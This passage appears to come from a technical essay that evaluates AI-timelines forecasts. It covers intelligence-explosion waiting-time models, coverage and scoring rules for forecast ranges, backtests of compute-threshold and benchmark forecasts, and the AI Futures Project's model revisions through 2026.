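All three definitions are reasonable, and a modeller who borrows the 4.5 months without checking its definition can move the date by more than seven months. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses the last one. Li and colleagues use the constant-growth definition for their simulations, and obtain these results for improvements of different sizes:

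| Effect of each improvement on A | Average explosion time | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% increase | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold increase | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

The smooth model is a good approximation when improvements are small, because hundreds of short waits average out. With large improvements, a few early waits largely determine the explosion date. If each improvement doubles A, the first wait alone contributes about 42% of the variance. For the same average explosion time, the date is less predictable when improvements vary in size than when they are all equal.

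Nobody knows which row is closest to real research. Li and colleagues say the size of an improvement has no direct empirical counterpart, and their numbers are meant to illustrate theorems rather than forecast AI development. The narrow range for 1% improvements also depends on the waits being independent. A chip shortage would delay many small improvements together, and Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that shocks to technologies often persist from one year to the next.

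### Uncertainty as the explosion approaches

In Li and colleagues' model, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms as the explosion gets closer, but not relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the process is in the same position as at the start, except that everything runs faster. The remaining time therefore has the same distribution as before, on a shorter scale.

When each improvement doubles A, the average remaining time is 19 months at the start, with a standard deviation of about 7 months. By the time the average has fallen to 1.9 months, the standard deviation is about 0.7 months. The standard deviation is 37% of the average in both cases, even though the observer knows all the parameters. Data can reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but not about how long future waits will be.

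This affects how early people would have to prepare. Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place, and its designers want a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling, they would have to start while the average wait for the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months. The assumed starting point is 4.5 months, so starting then would be too late for a 95% chance.

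Uncertainty about ε can have a much larger effect than random waits. In the smooth model, the time to explosion is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. With g at 15.4% a month, the explosion comes after 16.7 months if ε is 0.39, about 14 years if ε is 0.039 and about 139 years if ε is 0.0039. As ε approaches its critical value of zero, where r equals 1, this time grows without limit.

If all small positive values of ε are about equally likely, values between 0.001 and 0.01 have a tenth of the probability of values between 0.01 and 0.1, but their waits are ten times as long. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the average wait. There are infinitely many such ranges between any positive number and zero, so the average is infinite, even though the explosion is certain for every positive ε.

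The average wait can be infinite even when a long wait is unlikely. Li and colleagues fit a lognormal distribution to one of the published intervals for r, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. If r were known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubled A, random timing alone would be extremely unlikely to cause a wait of more than five years.

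Anyone running a Monte Carlo simulation with such a distribution should therefore report the median and percentiles. The average wouldn't settle as the number of runs increased, because an occasional run with ε very close to zero would be long enough to raise it again.

Ord pointed out that software efficiency can't reach infinity if every trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, but Li and colleagues show that growth can still be extreme. If r is 1.39 and new software takes three months to start helping with research, software efficiency (A) eventually squares about every 6.4 months. This delay is plausible, since Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

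### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, improvements of equal size arrive at a constant average rate. Under acceleration, each one raises the logarithm of that rate by

ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is approximately

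n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the accepted chance of error. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, a false alarm or a missed acceleration, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19.

For 10% improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × ln(1.1), or 0.0372, and the formula gives about 29 observations. For 1% improvements, ℓ is 0.00388 and the formula gives about 129. The exact minimums are 30 and 130. An improvement a tenth as large requires only about four and a half times as many observations, because the expected wait changes far more by the hundredth improvement than by the tenth, which makes later waits much more informative.

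Small improvements also arrive more often, so the observer can decide earlier. With 1% improvements, the decision comes after about 6.6 months on average, when A has grown 3.6-fold and about ten months remain before the explosion. With 10% improvements, it comes after about 11.4 months, when A has grown 17-fold and five and a half months remain. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine of them, which takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months before the explosion.

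These figures assume an unusually well-informed observer, who sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and knows the initial rate. The observer also knows in advance how strong any acceleration would be and that it would have begun with the first observation, and decides only once whether progress has accelerated. Someone who checked after every improvement would have more chances to raise a false alarm and would need a stricter test.

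Li and colleagues suggest that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Someone outside an AI company would also struggle to count improvements. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, three of which were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. The manuscripts belonged to 372 groups of related results, so even a complete list didn't show how many separate advances it contained.

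## Checking forecast ranges against outcomes

A theoretical argument can give reason to think a forecast range leaves something out, but testing whether ranges are too narrow in practice requires comparing them with outcomes. The basic measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals.

### Coverage, sharpness and scoring rules

Measuring coverage takes many outcomes. If a method's ranges have a true coverage of 90%, ten independent outcomes will all fall inside them about 35% of the time. With 80% coverage, this happens about 11% of the time, so a perfect record over ten forecasts is only about three times as likely at 90% coverage as at 80%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes roughly 130 independent outcomes.

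Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster who gives nine absurdly wide ranges and one impossible one will have a coverage of 90% without having forecast anything. Scoring rules therefore reward sharpness, the narrowness of the ranges, as well as coverage. A common rule for 80% ranges is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses it

where a lower score is better. If a milestone arrives in 2030, a range of 2028 to 2036 scores 8 and a range of 2025 to 2045 scores 20. If it arrives in 2038, the narrow range scores 28 and the wide one still scores 20.

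Because of the factor of 10, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the 10th and 90th percentiles they actually believe. Moving the upper end of the range one year later always loses them one point, but it saves them ten if the milestone comes later still. The move is therefore worthwhile as long as they think those later dates have more than a 10% chance. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

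These measures are most informative when the forecaster fixed the forecast before knowing the outcomes. In a retrodiction, the modeller already knows the outcomes and may have used them to set the ranges, or discarded versions that missed them. A backtest, such as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs, fits the model only to earlier data, but the person who chose the fitting procedure could still have seen the later data.

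### Counting systems above a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, so regulators need to know how many such systems to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number up to 2028. Each run of their simulation has five steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year with some random variation.
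2. Assign 40% of it to training publicly released systems in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest system's share of that training compute, between 5% and 50%, which determines the largest system's size.
4. Divide the training compute among systems of different sizes.
5. Draw systems at random within each band of sizes until the compute runs out, then count those above the threshold.

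The growth rate in the first step is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. Kumar and Manning call this weighting subjective. The fourth step uses the formula

A = m^k

where m is a system's size as a fraction of the largest system's, and A is the share of training compute that goes to systems of that size or smaller. They draw k between 0.9 and 1.1. With k at 1, systems within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and the next tenfold band gets 9%.

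The count depends strongly on the largest system's share. In one of Kumar and Manning's examples, a share of 5% allows about 56 systems in each tenfold band, while 50% allows about five. Their evidence for the share is one value per year since 2017, excluding 2018, which they treat as an outlier.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times and took the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. To validate it, they retrodicted the counts for 2020 to 2023. The table gives the observed count, with the model's range in brackets:

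| Training operations | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
| Above 10^24 | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
| Above 10^25 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

All 12 counts fall inside their ranges, which Kumar and Manning consider strong evidence that the ranges for future years will hold. But four of the 12 are zeros that the model predicted with near certainty, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the ranges have the right width. If the other eight were independent, all of them would fall inside their ranges 43% of the time at a true coverage of 90% (0.9^8), and 17% of the time at 80% (0.8^8). They aren't independent, because a system above 10^25 operations also counts towards both lower thresholds.

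A bigger problem is that the model was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which include all four test years. For example, Kumar and Manning set the upper limit for the largest system's share at 50% to accommodate GPT-3, which used 46% of the recorded training compute in 2020, and then tested the model on 2020. In four of the eight informative cases, the model's median equals the observed count exactly. This is much less surprising for a model already fitted to the data than it would be for a forecast with ranges this wide.

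The model they tested also differs from the one they used to forecast. In the retrodiction, every share between 5% and 50% was equally likely. For 2025 onwards, they favoured smaller shares because they expect more companies to train systems at the frontier. That reasoning is sensible, but the retrodiction didn't test it. Favouring smaller shares raises the median number of systems above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 from 137 to 165.

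The 2024 data provide a somewhat better check, because the main fit did not use them. The model gave 23 systems above 10^25 operations by the end of that year, with a range of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI had counted 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 system to its estimated actual value, which removed much of the uncertainty.

The forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 systems above 10^25 operations, with a range of 32 to 64, and seven above 10^26, with a range of 3 to 11. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 systems above the lower threshold and another 22 that might be above it. The list's count is therefore between 33 and 55, which is inside the forecast range, with half a year of releases still to come. Only two systems on the list have estimates above 10^26, so that count had to rise by at least one to reach its forecast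 range.

Even a complete list for December 2025 would leave some doubt, because companies often don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI includes eight of the 33 systems without a numerical estimate, based on their performance and their developers' resources. When Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 12 of the 33 systems have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold. A forecast of this kind therefore has to specify which list it will be checked against.

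Checking a forecast range against outcomes also requires a rule for which systems to count. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable systems, which leaves out many smaller ones, and they acknowledge that their ranges don't allow for this. As a possible correction, they tried giving smaller systems more of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. This raised the median for 2028 to 359, above the main forecast's range of 103 to 306.

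Another forecast from the same database shows how much the range depends on the modeller. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable systems above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24, with a 90% range of 12 to 38. A count of 60 would be well above their range but between Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios.

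### Backtesting forecasts of benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of the best AI systems. Two methods go directly from an input, either the release date or the training compute, to the score. The other four first use the input to predict a general measure of capability, z, and then convert z into a score. With the release date as input, the equations are

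z = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The second equation is an S-curve, which keeps the score between 0 and 100%. One option for z is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two systems gave the better answer. The other option is PC-1, the single number that best summarises a system's scores on several benchmarks. An advantage of the two-step methods is that they can use every system to fit the second equation, even though they use only the few best systems to fit the first.

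For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 systems by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally used the first three to predict the fourth. This is called an expanding window. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the best systems, in percentage points across six benchmarks:

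| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The backtest avoids the main fault of Kumar and Manning's retrodiction, because each prediction uses only earlier systems. But it scores few frontier systems, and some test windows are as short as two months, so small differences between routes may be due to chance. Choosing the best route after seeing all six results also makes that route's error look slightly smaller than it should. The backtest measures the error of single predictions, so it provides no evidence about the coverage of the ranges that Pimpale and colleagues later published.

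They then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo, since Elo ratings were available for more of the leading systems. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1. The table compares these forecasts with the results at the end of 2025 and with the median forecast from a survey, both reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

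| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, which assume that developers work hard to get the best from each system, missed by 6 and 16 points. That is a typical error of about 12, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low. Part of the gap arose because it used scores that METR had obtained without much effort to optimise the agents, and the final result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of their data came from systems that predate reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before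 answering.

For RE-Bench, they also forecast when AI would match the human score of 1. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date and near the early end of the range. The outcome seems to fall within the range, but the range spanned almost eight years.

The forecast date for a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. A late result could reflect flaws in the benchmark rather than slow progress. Epoch AI found that the systems it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a 90% score may be out of reach if many of the remaining problems are flawed.

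### A survey with no simulation

For the survey in the table, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. They didn't use a common model, and some just extended recent trends. On RE-Bench, their median forecast was much closer to the actual result than Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, but it was slightly further off on the other two benchmarks. Three benchmarks are too few to rank the methods, but these results don't show an advantage for the simulation.

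Participants could add 80% ranges, which makes it possible to check coverage:

| Question | Number of ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |
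| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

About 81% of the 684 ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the rate expected of 80% ranges. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because all 684 ranges concern just five results. If the best Cybench score had been ten points lower, many of the ranges that missed it would have contained it. Having more forecasters gives more information about people's judgement on these questions, but it doesn't add independent outcomes.

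The participants did worse on revenue. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which was based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, so even starting from $6.4 billion they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

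The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its systems. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a scoring rule for yes-or-no forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). These medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the participants, but the result shows that people who forecast test scores well may not forecast the consequences of those scores well.

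### Biological anchors after six years

Nobody can score Cotra's median date of about 2050 yet, but some of her inputs can be checked against later data. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to a 600-fold increase and a 140,000-fold one. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, finds an even larger gap for Davidson's model, with growth of about 12-fold a year against an assumed 2.5-fold.

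The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. The models left out the growing length of training runs, but roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she expected progress there to be harder than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could optimise directly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the opposite was true, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress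 than on any other main part of her model.

Even if Cotra had given this input a range instead of a single value, the range might not have included the later estimate of threefold progress a year, which means halving every 7.6 months. The other evidence she cited suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, so a range based on the literature of the time would have missed the later estimate. To include it, she would have had to allow for the possibility that all of her sources had measured the wrong kind of task.

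With updated growth rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030. Cotra's original forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasts now typically give. If AGI arrives around 2030, the date will fall outside her central 80% range because of an input she held fixed.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this favourable view of the model, arguing that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That may turn out to be true, but the growth data can't show it because they measure how fast compute increased, not how much AGI needs.

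The low end of Cotra's compute requirement can be tested against xAI's Grok-3, which was released in early 2025 and trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If algorithms had become about 240 times as efficient since 2020, that was equivalent to roughly 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, ten times the median of her lifetime hypothesis. Grok-3 didn't transform the world, so about half of that hypothesis's range now looks wrong. But Cotra gave the hypothesis only 5% of her total probability, so this result barely changes her overall forecast.

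### The first year of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made specific predictions for 2025, and its own team graded them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The team calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June as predicted. Compute grew mostly on schedule, although the team couldn't tell whether any company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

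The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the team averaged by category to keep compute from dominating, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the lower figures because its main uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. That is a fair reason, but the choice can move the projected date for full automation of coding by 11 months. The scenario put that date at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, it would be May 2027, and at 58%, April 2028.

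Whether progress was on schedule also depends on which curve readers take as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the *AI 2027* website.

The grading can't measure calibration, because the scenario gave single values without ranges. The scenario also reached superintelligence in 2027, years before Lifland's median date for AGI, which Epoch AI gives as around 2031. Slower progress therefore didn't necessarily contradict his own forecast. Even so, the exercise is more informative than a retrodiction, because the team published its predictions before the events and reported the misses.

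### From short-range results to a one-time milestone

The AI Digest survey offers direct evidence that accuracy on short-range forecasts is little guide to accuracy on long-range dates. Participants also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 and those who expected it later can't both be right, but they did about equally well on the benchmark questions for 2025, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant.

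Suppose two modellers extend METR's trend in the same way but disagree about the time horizon an automated coder would need. They will make identical forecasts of time horizons in 2027, so an accurate forecast will support both models equally. Benchmark thresholds can also be misleading. AI outscored human experts on RE-Bench in 2025, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so the result doesn't mean that AI can automate that research.

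The most useful intermediate outcomes are those on which the models disagree. For a path as fast as *AI 2027*'s, the original timelines model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Its newer model implies about a year. This gap of about four doublings is larger than most errors in measuring horizons, provided that evaluators have long enough tasks.

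Other outcomes could test the threshold. If AI reaches an 80% horizon of 1.5 months and companies still need their human programmers, Jurkovic's central estimate for the superhuman coder was too low. Sarma and colleagues similarly propose that governments watch for AI completing software projects that take several weeks and for AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are much closer to the final milestone than a benchmark score is.

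How much AI speeds up research is also worth measuring, because the models' forecasts depend heavily on it. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's randomised trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down, but Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The AI Futures Project notes that even a twofold speed-up in coding would speed up research as a whole by much less, because compute still limits experiments.

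Intermediate tests will reveal bad ranges much sooner than they confirm good ones. A team that published ten independent forecasts a year would take 13 years to collect the 130 outcomes needed to reliably distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. But three misses among its first five 90% ranges would be strong evidence that the ranges were poorly calibrated, since calibrated ranges would miss at least three times out of five with a probability of less than 1%.

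## Differences between model structures and adjustment by judgement

Modellers often replace a model's equations long before anyone can check from outcomes whether its ranges were calibrated. The AI Futures Project replaced its model's equations in December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027*, and compared the dates the old and new models gave for a superhuman coder. With Lifland's median parameters, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

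### Where the five years came from

The modellers divided the delay roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Parameters |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Equations, plus a programming mistake |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year | Input forecasts |
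| Compute for experiments included as an input to research | 1 year | Equations |

About 0.6 years of the first item came from new data, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old model predicted with its median settings. The modellers say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

The two-year item has two causes. First, the old model implied, without the modellers realising it, that if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely. In the research equation, the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Second, the old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Half of that overestimate came from the programming mistake that titotal's backcast exposed, and half from an optimistic choice of formula, so the mistake explains less than one of the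 five years.

The old model's range included the new date. Lifland's original 80% range for the simpler method ran from October 2025 to 2039, so a five-year shift is more than a third of its width. But the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median, so that median falls just outside the new 80% range.

The old range included December 2031 for reasons unrelated to the later corrections. It was wide because the doubling time was uncertain and some runs used slower growth curves, but no run allowed for a shortage of experiment compute. In the earlier worked example, the accelerating curve with a ten-year threshold gave an 80% range of 21 to 74 months from April 2025. December 2031 is 80 months after April 2025, so a modeller confident in that curve would have published a range that excluded the new date.

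### Dates from other equations

Kokotajlo tested how the curve's shape affects the new model's forecast. With his settings, the forecast date for an automated coder was 2029. Using a plain exponential for time horizons moved it to 2034, and combining the exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months moved it back to 2030. Defensible choices about the same chart therefore shifted the date by four to five years.

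Other models use different equations and forecast different events:

| Model | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, accelerating curve | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, exponential curve | Superhuman coder | September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder | 2029 |
| The same with an exponential curve | Automated coder | 2034 |
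| Kwa's simpler model | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Extrapolated revenue of AI companies | Revenue of $100 trillion a year, most of world output | End of 2031 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |

The milestones differ. A superhuman coder is harder to achieve than an automated coder, because it has to match a project where each coder is as good as the project's best, works 30 times faster and has 30 copies. GATE's date refers to tasks across the whole economy. A single forecast could include an automated coder in 2029 and AGI in 2034, so the five-year gap is not necessarily a disagreement.

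Thomas Kwa's model for METR has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, on which he based it. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and its two main equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C×S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks AI can do. Dividing L by 1−f represents people moving to the tasks AI can't do. At 50% automation, each remaining task has twice as many people, and at 99% it has a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises after that.

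Going from 50% to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the required growth is between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the product of his current rates for software and hardware, this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

In Kwa's equation, AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it. The AI Futures Model uses a curve for coding that would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of compute. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of his range, his curve takes 5.1 years to go from 50% to 99%. If the same curve levelled off at 105%, it would go from 50% to complete automation in 3.4 years. Below 50%, where Kwa places current systems, the two versions are almost identical, so present data can't show which is right.

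One reader of Kwa's note turned off algorithmic progress in the model and still got 99% automation by 2045, which suggests that the assumed automation curve and the compute forecast strongly influence the date. Kwa still suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland thought Kwa's simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output implied.

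### Adjusting the output

Forecasters rarely publish a model's output as their own view. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model's output for his own forecast of the automated coder, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027.

His two main reasons were that the model might contain unknown mistakes and that it didn't treat training data as a separate constraint. He also cited a precedent from April 2025, when he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, although one version of the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028. He thought the later date had held up better.

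Kokotajlo's intuition was that the automated coder was no more than five years away. This conflicted with what the model implied, and he mostly deferred to the model. He then added a year out of caution, which moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland's judgement put his median for an automated coder 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks 1.5 years earlier. He therefore shortened the time between the two milestones by roughly three years, because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy.

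These adjustments weaken the claim that the model produces the forecast. Lifland moved the 90th percentile by 23 years without using an equation, and he moved the median by more than the modellers attribute to adding experiment compute. The model still influenced the forecasters. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2033 to 2035 in November 2025 because of the new model's early results. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 after an argument behind the *AI 2027* model convinced him, though he suspected it did so because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. The published forecast is therefore a judgement informed by the model, and any later score will measure the forecaster and the model together.

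Readers easily miss the difference. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, from 2027 to the 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project, this article and several others compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's date at median parameters, and mistook the website's default output, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

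### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the main equations stayed the same. Both forecasters lowered their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

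The lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant doubling time of four months. The faster doubling saves 1.5 months on each remaining doubling, or more than a year if eleven remain. Part of the faster doubling may reflect the choice of tasks rather than AI progress, since the modellers had also switched to METR's newer task suite, which gives a steeper trend.

In August the AI Futures Project changed the model's structure to rely less on the disputed threshold and curve for time horizons. It added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

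The simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

t = T × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for today's uplift (U₀), 20 for the uplift at which the automated coder arrives (U*), and five months for the doubling time (T). That leaves 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

The threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising U* to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But the starting value matters much more. Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. With his other settings, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13. Although measurements of current uplift are disputed, using them as the anchor is an improvement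 on guessing about the future, because better studies can narrow their range.

According to the update, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. The modellers acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

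The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had been 2031 in December 2025 and about the end of 2028 in August.

The reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate covers one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have made progress between 1.2 and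 2.4 times as fast. The modellers published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that AI's feedback on research was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because progress can be 1.7 times as fast today and still slow down once compute and staff stop growing. Their model also separates the narrow skills used to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that affect the economy, so AI research could accelerate without an equally fast change elsewhere. The model therefore allows research to be automated early and GATE's milestone to be reached much later.

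Large revisions don't by themselves show that the earlier forecasts were bad. For a consistent forecaster,

variance now = expected variance later + variance of the change in the mean

If new evidence typically moves a forecaster's mean date by three years, the standard deviation of the current forecast should be at least three years. Lifland's December range easily allowed for moves of that size, but a range of one year either side of the median would have been too narrow. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. The uncertainty could still rise if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

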